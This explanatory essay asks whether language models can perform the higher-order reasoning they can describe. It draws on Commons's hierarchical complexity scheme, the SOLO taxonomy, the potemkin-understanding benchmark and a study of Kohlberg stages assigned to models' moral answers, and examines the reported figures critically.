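# Describing and performing higher-order reasoning in language models

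## What higher-order reasoning is, and how describing it differs from performing it

Higher-order reasoning takes the results of simpler reasoning and organises them. A lawyer who compares the contract law of two countries reasons this way, because each body of law is already an organised set of rules and the lawyer compares the two sets as wholes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can define this kind of reasoning, name its varieties and discuss them at length. Whether they also perform it on a case that is new to them is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test by asking the same model both to describe the reasoning and to carry it out.

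A child who can add and multiply can work out 4 + 1 and 3 × 5, but to work out 3 × (4 + 1), the child must combine the two skills in the right order. Adding first and then multiplying gives 15, while multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 1 gives 13, which is wrong. The child could also multiply each number in the bracket by 3 and add the products, 12 + 3. Both correct methods always give the same answer because of the distributive law, a(b + c) = ab + ac. Someone could practise adding and multiplying separately for years without encountering this law.

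### The Model of Hierarchical Complexity

The psychologist Michael Commons and his collaborators built a general measure of difficulty on cases like this one. Their Model of Hierarchical Complexity ranks tasks by the layers of simpler actions that a person must coordinate to complete them, and each rank is an "order of hierarchical complexity". Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, set three conditions for an action to stand one order above others:

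- its definition refers to actions of the next lower order;
- it organises two or more of those actions;
- it organises them non-arbitrarily, so that not every arrangement will do.

Working out a × (b + c) meets all the conditions, and Commons and colleagues place it at order 8, one above simple adding and multiplying at order 7. Multiplication is at the same order as addition, even though it is defined as repeated addition, because the additions need no particular organisation. For example, 5 + 5 + 5 has the same total whichever 5 comes first.

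The formal version also depends on whether the sequence of actions changes the outcome. Joining two actions of order n makes a coordination, which belongs to order n + 1, when at least one sequence changes the outcome. When two actions give the same outcome in any sequence, joining them makes a chain, which keeps the order of its highest member. A column of a hundred additions is therefore no higher in order than a single addition. In *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* (2007), Commons calls this extra length horizontal complexity and counts it in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions a task involves.

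For people, a problem's order seems to affect its difficulty far more than its length does. Commons and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with four sets of problems in mathematics and science, in which a problem's order predicted success almost by itself. Adding the number of calculations raised the share of explained variation by only 0.025 for balance-beam problems and 0.013 for algebra. These figures come from the scheme's own developers and concern people. A computer adds long columns of numbers easily, and tasks may not rank the same way by difficulty for a language model as for a person. For language models, the scheme is more useful as an exact account of what a higher-order answer has to contain than as a predictor of difficulty.

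Commons also notes that a person who simply adds will reach the right answer to 3 × (4 + 1). So a correct answer does not prove that anyone coordinated anything, and a good test needs cases in which the simpler operation gives a different answer.

The orders that matter for language models are formal reasoning, the last stage in Jean Piaget's theory of child development, and the orders above it. The numbers below follow Commons's 2007 list.

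| Order | What the action does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (10) | Relates variables by logic or evidence, one line at a time | A library charges 20 pence a day and a reader owes £1.40, so the book is seven days late |
| Systematic (11) | Coordinates several such relations into a system | The library sets fines, loan periods and numbers of copies together, because each changes the effect of the others |
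| Metasystematic (12) | Compares whole systems by their properties | Two libraries' rulebooks both cover every case, but only one of them never gives two verdicts on the same case |
| Paradigmatic (13) | Fits metasystems together into a new paradigm | Psychophysics, which relates physical stimuli to sensations by measurement |
| Cross-paradigmatic (14) | Fits paradigms together into a new field | Perhaps the joining of algebra and geometry in the seventeenth century |

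The library example is invented. The psychophysics example comes from a scoring manual by Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005), *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*. They count psychophysics as a new paradigm, but deny that interdisciplinary work such as psychobiology is automatically cross-paradigmatic. The last row includes "perhaps" because they concede that they have hardly examined the cross-paradigmatic order. So few people can solve tasks of that complexity that, for now, one can only analyse historical examples.

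The orders are safer to cite by name than by number, because the numbering varies between sources. Metasystematic is 12 both in the 2007 list, which runs from 0 to 14, and in the 2014 list, which adds a fifteenth order at the top. But Shah, Commons and Harrigan (2020), in *Comparisons of Animal “Smarts” Using the First Four Stages*, insert an "automatic" stage at number 1, for the behaviour of single-celled organisms, which raises every later number by one. The reference site Learning Discourses, in *Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, likewise counts 17 orders. "Order 13" can therefore mean metasystematic in one paper and paradigmatic in another.

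A stage, in this literature, is the highest order of task that a person has completed successfully. The manual bases the score on how the person organises information, whatever the topic. It also lists words that are common at each stage: "bureaucratic" and "structural" for the systematic, and "parallelism", "heteronomy" and "proportionality" for the metasystematic. Commons and colleagues offer these words as help with a first classification, but require a full analysis before scoring. This caution is important with language models because a writer can use "proportionality" in every paragraph without comparing any two systems. It applies equally to other stage theories that researchers have applied to models, such as Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral judgement and Robert Kegan's stages of adult development, which *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) assigns to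 models' written answers. A stage assigned this way labels the text and does not establish that a mind at that stage produced it.

### Points side by side and points related

Commons grades tasks, but teachers more often have to grade answers. Two Australian academics, John Biggs and Kevin Collis, devised the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) for this purpose and published it in 1982. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) sets out the taxonomy's five levels in a form meant for automated examinations. Suppose a teacher asks why 7 × 98 is easy to work out in one's head.

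- **Prestructural:** the answer misses the point or repeats the question. "Because it is a simple sum."
- **Unistructural:** it gives one relevant point. "98 is close to 100."
- **Multistructural:** it gives several points and leaves them unconnected. "98 is close to 100. Seven hundreds are 700. Seven twos are 14."
- **Relational:** it joins the points into a whole. "98 is 100 less 2, so seven 98s are seven 100s less seven 2s, which is 700 − 14 = 686."
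- **Extended abstract:** it generalises the whole to cases outside the question. "Multiplying a sum or a difference means multiplying each part, so any number near a round one will do: 6 × 1,003 is 6,000 + 18."

Everything in the multistructural answer is true and relevant, but its sentences could be shuffled without loss. This makes it a rough counterpart of the chain in Commons's scheme, and adding a tenth true sentence would leave it at the same level. The relational answer uses the same facts and adds a checkable claim about how they depend on one another. John Hattie and Gavin Brown, in their report for the New Zealand school-testing project asTTle (2004), quote Biggs and Collis as saying that at this step the student forms an overarching principle that can be derived from the information given. The extended abstract answer goes beyond that information. In a summary reproduced in the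 teaching blog Learning Spy's *Going SOLO* (2011), Biggs describes it as generalising the whole "to as yet untaught applications", such as 6 × 1,003.

The level describes the answer, even when the question invites an answer at a particular level. Hattie and Brown illustrate the upper four levels with questions about Picasso's painting *Guernica*, from who painted it to what Picasso was saying through it. A student can answer the last question with a sentence memorised from a guidebook. Mikhelson argues that grading by structure makes the criteria observable and hard to dispute, but his paper is a theoretical proposal. In practice, panels of teachers for the New Zealand tests decided each item's level by a majority of at least two thirds, so they evidently did not always agree.

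SOLO offers a way to distinguish restatement from abstraction, which look alike in writing. Restating means repeating the given material in other words without adding a relation that anyone could check, even if the vocabulary is advanced. Abstracting means drawing a relation or property from several cases and using it to reach a conclusion about a new one.

### Describing and performing

In his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A person who can recite every maxim of good chess may still play badly, and a strong player may be unable to state the maxims that describe her play. Ryle argued that skill does not consist of consulting such maxims before acting, because consulting them well would itself take skill.

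For language models, describing and performing can be distinguished as two kinds of output, without settling what, if anything, a model knows. *Describing* a form of reasoning means naming, defining or explaining it. *Performing* it means producing an answer to a new case that has the structure this form of reasoning requires. For example, a model describes the distributive law by writing it out and explaining it, and performs the reasoning by using the law to simplify an expression it has not seen before. A paired test asks the same model for a description and a matching performance, and compares the two scores.

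Children tend to do something before they can describe it. In the scoring manual's example of tidying up, a very young child puts toys into a box, an older one can say "put toys away", and a still older one explains that they are doing it to get some cookies. Each report builds on the step before it. A language model, however, learns from the reports. It can be trained on thousands of explanations of how scholars compare legal systems before it produces any comparison itself, so its ability to explain such comparisons is not evidence that it could already make them.

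### How a model might learn one without the other

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to reduce its errors until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. They then train it further for particular uses, such as answering questions. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) warn against inferring that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. People easily make this inference because, until recently, every fluent speaker they met was a thinking person. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is command of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, which is the use of language to reason and act in the world. They judged that the models of early 2024 had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional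 competence.

Mahowald and colleagues' distinction is close to the one between describing and performing, but not the same. Defining metasystematic reasoning correctly takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and they count that knowledge as functional. A model could have it and still fail to compare two systems.

The models have also changed since then. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, contrasts ordinary language models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning transcript, before its answer. The answer may depend on some of these steps, while others may only mention a kind of thinking, as when the model writes that it will take a wider perspective and then continues as before.

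Many experiments now also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. In *ToST*, for example, Ling and Yu (2026) built tutoring dialogues in which language models played the students, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate the SOLO level of the students' reasoning five times, before and after tutoring. Repeating the rating evens out chance variation but doesn't correct a bias shared by all five ratings, since the judge can score learned vocabulary as structure each time.

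Models are likely to learn to describe higher-order reasoning more easily than to perform it. Textbooks, encyclopedias and scoring manuals define such reasoning and describe its stages, often with example sentences for each stage, and a program that predicts text well will learn to produce similar text. The work behind a hard piece of reasoning is recorded less fully. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that the written solution to a simple problem, such as routine algebra, follows the process that produced it, while the solution to a complex problem results from extensive reasoning that was never written down. Training on such solutions exposes a model to finished proofs but few of the failed attempts behind them.

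Preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer, may widen the difference. Raters can quickly tell whether an answer sounds thoughtful, but checking that it relates two systems correctly takes longer. This argument is not based on direct measurements of the effect on higher-order reasoning, but a finding in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) is consistent with it. The features that best predicted a high moral stage were the answers' semantic density, roughly how much content the wording carries (a correlation of 0.61), and the complexity of their syntax (0.55). Better reasoning might also be written in denser prose, so the correlations do not show that style alone earned the scores.

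An early result is consistent with this expectation but doesn't prove it. *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) separated planning how to answer a question from carrying out the plan. Models did better and more consistently on planning, frequently scoring above 95 per cent, based partly on human annotators' judgments of whether the approach was rational. The researchers claim only that the models can "imitate" this kind of reasoning. But planning how to answer a particular question takes more than giving a definition, so the study compares two kinds of performance as much as it compares description with performance.

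This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Training text also contains millions of worked examples, and developers train many reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which directly rewards performing the reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, models should score higher on describing a kind of reasoning than on performing it in matched tasks. The gap should be larger on unfamiliar cases than on textbook ones, and smaller in reasoning models. A model that did both equally well on new cases would count against the hypothesis. A gap in scores would not be enough to confirm it, because performing may be harder for people too, just as most people who can define a fugue cannot write one. The hypothesis would have stronger support if a model explained a concept correctly and then misused it in a way that no confused human would, a pattern researchers have named a potemkin.

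## Defining a concept and then using it

Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the missing word in a four-line poem so that the poem followed that scheme. The first line ended in "out" and the missing word ended the third, so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o answered "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it answered that they do not.

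Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a failure like this a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They argue that no human would give this combination of answers. The example alone doesn't show this, because "soft" sounds close to "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines, and a person filling in the poem in a hurry might also write a word that doesn't fit and notice on rereading. Their case rests on an exact definition of a potemkin and a count of how often models fail in this way.

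### Keystones and potemkins

The definition treats a concept as a rule for sorting cases. Let X be the set of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haikus. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that maps a string to 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and to 0 otherwise. One interpretation, f∗, is correct. The set Fₕ contains all the interpretations that people might hold, both f∗ and the incorrect ones.

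People get concepts wrong in regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will write every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher can expose the mistake with a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept, and every question in the set is needed. Formally, a keystone is a minimal set S of strings from X such that, if f belongs to Fₕ and f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S, then f = f∗.

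An invented case shows how this works. Suppose that people only ever hold the first three readings of "haiku" in this table.

| Reading | 5-7-5 poem about frost | 4-4-4 poem | 5-7-5 poem that mentions Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | haiku | not | haiku |
| "Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables" | not | not | not |
| "Any poem of three lines" | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| A model's reading | haiku | not | not |

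The first two poems form a keystone because the only human reading that accepts the first and rejects the second is the correct one. The model does the same, so it passes. But it then rejects a valid haiku for mentioning Tuesday, which no person in this example would do. A model has potemkin understanding when its reading f agrees with the correct reading f∗ on every string in a keystone and yet f ≠ f∗. Any string on which the two disagree, such as the Tuesday poem, is a potemkin.

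Developers often test language models with exams written for people, such as the American AP exams for school pupils. If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that language models might have, keystone questions are a valid test of models when Fₗ = Fₕ, though it would be enough for every interpretation in Fₗ to be one that some person might have. Otherwise a model can pass the exam with an interpretation that the examiners never had to guard against. Its score still predicts how it will do on similar questions, so a model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95 per cent on another sample. But we can no longer infer from the score that the model can use the concepts the questions are about.

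The logic is sound, but applying it requires a list of the ways people misunderstand a concept, and nobody has such a list for any concept. In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues therefore assume that a correct definition is a keystone, meaning that it is enough to show understanding. They reason that when a person can clearly define a haiku, we trust that they understand what one is.

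### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme and analogy; 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Most require checking a case against a rule, which is formal reasoning in Commons's scheme, and none reaches the metasystematic order.

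The study tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves. They then set three tasks in which the model had to use the concept.

In the classification task, the model labeled each example as a true instance of the concept or not. Each concept in literature and game theory had ten examples, half of them true instances. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Doctoral students in economics supplied the games. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias,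 and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

In the generating task, the model produced an instance of the concept under added constraints. For example, it might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity", or create a game in which every payoff is a different number. In the editing task, the model changed an example to make it an instance of the concept or to stop it from being one, such as by filling a gap in a haiku or adding a line to a Reddit post to remove a bias.

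The paper reports a total of 3,159 labelled items, but its breakdown of 2,030 for classifying, 224 for generating and 791 for editing adds up to 3,045, or 3,269 with the definitions. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results.

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent). The table gives the share of wrong answers in the other tasks for concepts the same model had defined correctly. The rows for the three domains are simple averages of the seven models' published rates.

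| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All concepts | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report these results as "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.) The classifying rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, would score 1. An accuracy of 72.5 per cent therefore gives 2 × (1 − 0.725) = 0.55.

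If a model always answers a share k of the examples correctly and picks one of two answers at random for the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Twice its error rate is then 1 − k, the share it answers at random. For such a model, a doubled error rate of 0.55 would mean that it always answered 45 per cent of the examples correctly and answered the rest at random. Real models need not behave like this, and may instead be wrong with high confidence about a few kinds of example and right about all the others.

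The doubling makes the failures look larger. The paper describes the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions that a model answers wrongly, so a reader who takes this literally will believe that models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they misclassified just over a quarter. But only the classifying rates are doubled. The rates for generating and editing are plain shares of wrong answers. The game theory results confirm this, since Gemini and Qwen have a generating rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which means that each failed on all nine concepts. Even without doubling, models that defined a concept correctly failed to produce or repair an instance of it in two cases out of five.

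### What the failures are failures of

A simple lack of understanding would not explain how the results differ by domain, because a model that had not grasped a concept should have trouble both recognising examples and constructing them. The experts accepted about five in six of the examples of psychological biases that models wrote, but the models disagreed with the experts on a third of the Reddit posts. In game theory, by contrast, the models recognised four out of five examples correctly but failed seven times out of ten when they had to construct one.

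The tasks probably account for much of the difference. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose at random with fixed probabilities, and neither gains by changing their own. A prompt about this concept could ask for a game where Player 1 takes the first action with a probability of 0.3. That probability depends on Player 2's payoffs, so the model had to find payoffs that solve an equation. Someone who understands the concept can still get the algebra wrong. The literary prompts had a similar weakness, because the markers checked whether a response met the constraints, and a good analogy would break one if it left out the required word "gravity".

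The Reddit posts have the opposite problem, because the right answer is a matter of judgement. In one post, a 19-year-old describes a girlfriend who hides her phone and never talks about herself. Psychologists had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that others act from selfish motives. Even though the psychologists had the definition on screen, the researchers used the majority answer of three, so a model that agrees with an outvoted psychologist is marked wrong.

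The most informative results therefore come from tasks with clear answers and few added demands, such as classifying games. After giving a correct definition, the models got 21 per cent of these questions wrong, while guessing would get half wrong. This is a real gap between defining a concept and using it, though a smaller one than the headline rates suggest.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether one definition is too weak a keystone. A teacher would want to see a pupil apply the quadratic formula a few times before being sure the pupil understood it. So they ran a simulation in which a model had to define a concept and classify some examples correctly before they tested it on ten more. The probability of getting all ten right was 0.19 after a definition alone and 0.40 after a definition and four correct classifications. They describe the gain as modest, although the probability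 doubled. Ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of being right on each example would meet it only about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The result shows that a definition with a few correct uses is better evidence than a definition alone, but models that passed both tests were still more likely than not to make a mistake in the next ten examples.

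### Models as graders of their own answers

A model might fail these tasks because its idea of a concept is consistent but slightly wrong, or because it has no consistent idea and treats the same example differently on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed each model an instance it had written and asked whether it was a true instance of the concept. For example, a model that had written "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme might deny that they are a slant rhyme.

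Over the 2,880 instances, the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time, which the paper doubles to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so slightly more than half the time, which is worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were much more consistent, with incoherence scores of 0.04 and 0.03.

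Contradictions of this kind fit the formal definition badly because an interpretation f gives each string one value. A model that accepts an example in one query and rejects it in the next has no single f to compare with f∗. A consistent model can still be wrong. A model that always treated a haiku as having lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would have an incoherence score of 0, and DeepSeek-R1, among the most consistent models, got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

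The same idea led to a test that needs no human graders. It starts from a question in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. If the model answers correctly, it then writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. In a new query, the model grades each answer as correct or incorrect. Because a model might approve of everything, the test also has it insert a subtle error into its answer and then grade the altered version, which it should reject. Every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

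In their example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. It answered that the two were third cousins. As a grader, it wrongly rejected this answer. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people at the reunion, are third cousins.

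Mancoridis and colleagues count both wrong answers and rejections of right answers as failures, because a model that understood the concept would make neither mistake. When the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, however, its answer and its judgment agree, so the test misses the failure. They therefore call the result a lower bound, because the true number of failures must be at least the number of disagreements.

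The average rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected. The 0.62 figure does not establish a minimum share of concepts that the models misunderstood. Even 31 per cent is a true minimum only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some may not. The researchers prompted the grader to accept an answer only if its reasoning was "completely correct", so a right answer with one imprecise step could fail. A model asked to insert an error might also insert something harmless, then rightly approve the result. The researchers checked informally that the new questions stayed on the topic, but this would not detect either problem.

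The models also rank very differently on the two self-grading measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate on the automatic test, 0.36, and nearly the highest incoherence score. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate, 0.86, and a low incoherence score of 0.09. The two tests should roughly agree if they measured only how well a model grasps concepts, so each probably also depends on how strictly the model grades and how hard it makes its questions.

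### Whether people show the same gap

Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples of the models' mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make them, but they did not test people on the tasks. Some of the examples are persuasive. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to name a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (any length between 5 and 9 would work). But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate mistakes that people would not typically make, so the examples cannot show how people would do on the rest of the tasks.

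The omission is serious because the definition of a potemkin refers to people. Without a human comparison, the benchmark shows that models often define a concept correctly and misuse it, but not that they misuse it in ways no person would. The researchers already had data for part of this comparison, and could have compared how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two about a Reddit post with the models' 35 per cent.

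People can use things that they cannot explain. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many found that they could not explain what they had thought they understood. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell little or not at all for procedures, such as following a recipe.

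The illusion of explanatory depth is often a good reason to doubt people's claims to understand things, but it concerns a different gap from the one in the benchmark. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could use a zip but not explain it, whereas the models could explain a slant rhyme but not reliably recognise one. The illusion therefore doesn't show that people who define a concept correctly go on to misuse it.

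Physics teaching offers a closer parallel. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur describes students who can recite Newton's third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but still believe that a heavy truck exerts a larger force on a light car than the car exerts on the truck. So for people, too, a definition is not always a keystone. But many students make this same mistake, it follows from the everyday belief that bigger things push harder, and one question about a truck and a car reveals it. This is consistent with the theory's claim that human misunderstandings are few and structured.

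The criticism therefore defeats the assumption that a person who defines a concept correctly understands it, and with it the claim that every failure in the benchmark is strictly a potemkin. To establish that claim, researchers would have to show that the models' mistakes lack the regularity of the students' mistakes. The incoherence results suggest this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often rejected their own examples, but nobody knows how often people would reject theirs a few minutes later. Either way, the gap in scores shows that a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that their next use of the concept would be correct.

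### Reasoning models and later models

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model but gave R1 much more training in reasoning, so comparing their benchmark results is a fairly direct check of whether the gap is smaller in reasoning models. Both models defined most concepts correctly. R1 was slightly better at classifying, with 23.5 per cent of its answers wrong against 28.5 per cent for V3. The two models performed practically the same at generating, and R1 was worse at editing, with 52 per cent wrong against 36 per cent for V3.

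R1 misclassified only 9 per cent of the games, compared with about 24 per cent for V3, but it did somewhat worse than V3 on the Reddit posts. Writing out intermediate steps seems to have helped when the model could work out the answer from the definition by comparing payoffs one at a time, but not when the answer depended on a psychologist's reading of a stranger's post. One pair of models is too few to settle whether reasoning training closes the gap generally, but R1's poor editing results are evidence against it.

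All nine models in the tables date from 2024 or early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. The old rates probably overstate how often current models fail the game-theory tasks, because those tasks have checkable answers and newer models are much better at such problems. Those tasks would be easy to rerun because a program can mark them, but a rerun would need new examples, because Mancoridis and colleagues put their data online and the poems that were too recent for the 2024 models to have seen are old enough to be in the training data of 2026 models.

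## Moral dilemmas answered in the language of the highest stages

None of the concepts in the potemkin benchmark required a model to compare whole systems of rules. Moral dilemmas can require this, because a good answer may have to judge a system of laws instead of applying one law. Psychologists can grade the answers using the six stages of moral development that Lawrence Kohlberg proposed in 1969. Few adults reason mainly at the top two stages. When language models answer moral dilemmas, LLM judges place most of the answers in those two stages. These answers may contain the reasoning of those stages or only use its vocabulary.

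### Kohlberg's six stages

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying. An inventor in their town sells the only drug that could save her, and Heinz has tried every legal way to get it. Should he steal it? Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in their verdicts. The answers in this table are invented.

| Level | What the reasons appeal to | Why Heinz should steal the drug |
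|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | Avoiding punishment (Stage 1); one's own interests and fair exchange (Stage 2) | "His wife looks after him, so he needs her alive." |
| Conventional | Other people's approval (Stage 3); law, duty and social order (Stage 4) | "A husband has a duty to his wife. But he must pay the inventor back and accept his punishment, because society depends on people obeying the law." |
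| Postconventional | Rights and agreements that laws ought to serve (Stage 5); universal principles such as justice (Stage 6) | "If people didn't know whether they would be the inventor or the patient, they would agree to put her life before his property. A property law that forbids this theft is at fault." |

All three answers recommend theft, but someone could also argue against it at any of the three levels. The last answer uses a standard from outside the law to judge property law, so it roughly corresponds to metasystematic reasoning in Commons's scheme.

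In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) list the main criticisms of Kohlberg's theory: it favours individualistic cultures, is biased by gender and ignores the role of intuition and emotion in moral decisions. A high stage therefore describes a kind of argument and does not make the verdict right.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

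In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six familiar dilemmas: the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. The models, all released before 2026, ranged from the small Ministral 8B to the very large DeepSeek V3.1 and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

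The researchers gave each model every dilemma with three prompts. They asked for a direct answer in the first, asked the model to reason step by step before answering in the second, and asked it to answer as a moral philosopher in the third. They collected three answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge assigned a stage to each answer.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
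| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The judge placed 86 per cent of the models' answers at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20 per cent in the human reference. A breakdown by model in the appendix implies a share of roughly 98 per cent, because it lists Stage 4 answers only for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11 per cent each. The difference may come from how repeated answers were counted, but in both counts the models rarely argued from law and order alone.

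The type of prompt made little difference to the average stage, which was 5.20 for direct questions, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the moral philosopher prompt. These differences were not statistically significant, but the scale ends at 6, so the moral philosopher prompt closed about half the gap between the direct-question average and the maximum. Larger models tended to score higher, though even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17. Scores also varied little between dilemmas, from an average of 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

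### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that models learn the rhetorical conventions of mature moral reasoning from preference training, without the development that leads people to such reasoning. Human raters and automated graders tend to reward answers that mention rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so a model can learn to produce this language whenever a prompt contains a dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot prove this explanation.

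Some of the evidence comes from the models' choice of words. The researchers identified the words distinctive of each model's answers and mapped the models by similarity. Training seemed to matter more than size. Models with general preference training used a wide range of words about rights, dignity and fairness, and small models resembled much larger ones from the same family. Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, had a noticeably sparser moral vocabulary.

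However, Qwen3-30B Coder's sparser moral vocabulary did not come with a lower stage. It averaged 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1 and higher than GPT-4o (5.22). The general-purpose model closest to it in size, Qwen3-32B, averaged only 5.00, although Kasat and colleagues write that the coding model scored lower than comparable general-purpose models. Across all 13 models, the type of training had no significant effect on the stage. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which richer moral vocabulary leads to a higher stage.

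The judges may still have responded to a few key terms. Nearly every answer they placed at Stage 6 contained words typical of that stage, but an answer that really reasoned from universal principles would contain them too. The correlations of stage with dense wording and complex syntax are not secure evidence either, because when Kasat and colleagues combined eight measures of the answers' language in one analysis, none reliably predicted a model's average stage.

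To check the scoring, the researchers compared three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, which gave average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. The judges could still have disagreed about individual answers, and all three could have mistaken rhetoric for reasoning in the same way. No people scored the answers, so the study cannot rule out this shared error.

Even if the judges scored every answer correctly, a high stage would not be a sign that the model wasn't reasoning. Kasat and colleagues expect a model that truly reasons to resemble human adults, who are mostly at Stage 4, and to move up the stages as it gets larger. But a model's training text includes the finished arguments of moral philosophers, so the model could learn to reason at Stage 5 without passing through Stage 2. A professor of ethics would probably also answer all six dilemmas at the top two stages, and we would not conclude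 that she was only repeating phrases.

The models' answers are harder to interpret because the dilemmas are so well known. A model could reproduce a published argument about Heinz without being able to construct one for an unfamiliar case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, raise the related concern that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments in carefully curated scenarios, which may be weak evidence of the reasoning that models need in real use.

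Kasat and colleagues also treat the near-constant stage as a symptom, arguing that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about them. But the outputs were not identical. Across the models, nearly all answers favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all favoured following it in the doctor's dilemma. Two answers can share a stage and still use different facts to reach different verdicts. Georg Lind's Moral Judgment Test, which is also based on Kohlberg's theory, even counts applying the same moral value consistently across dilemmas as a skill.

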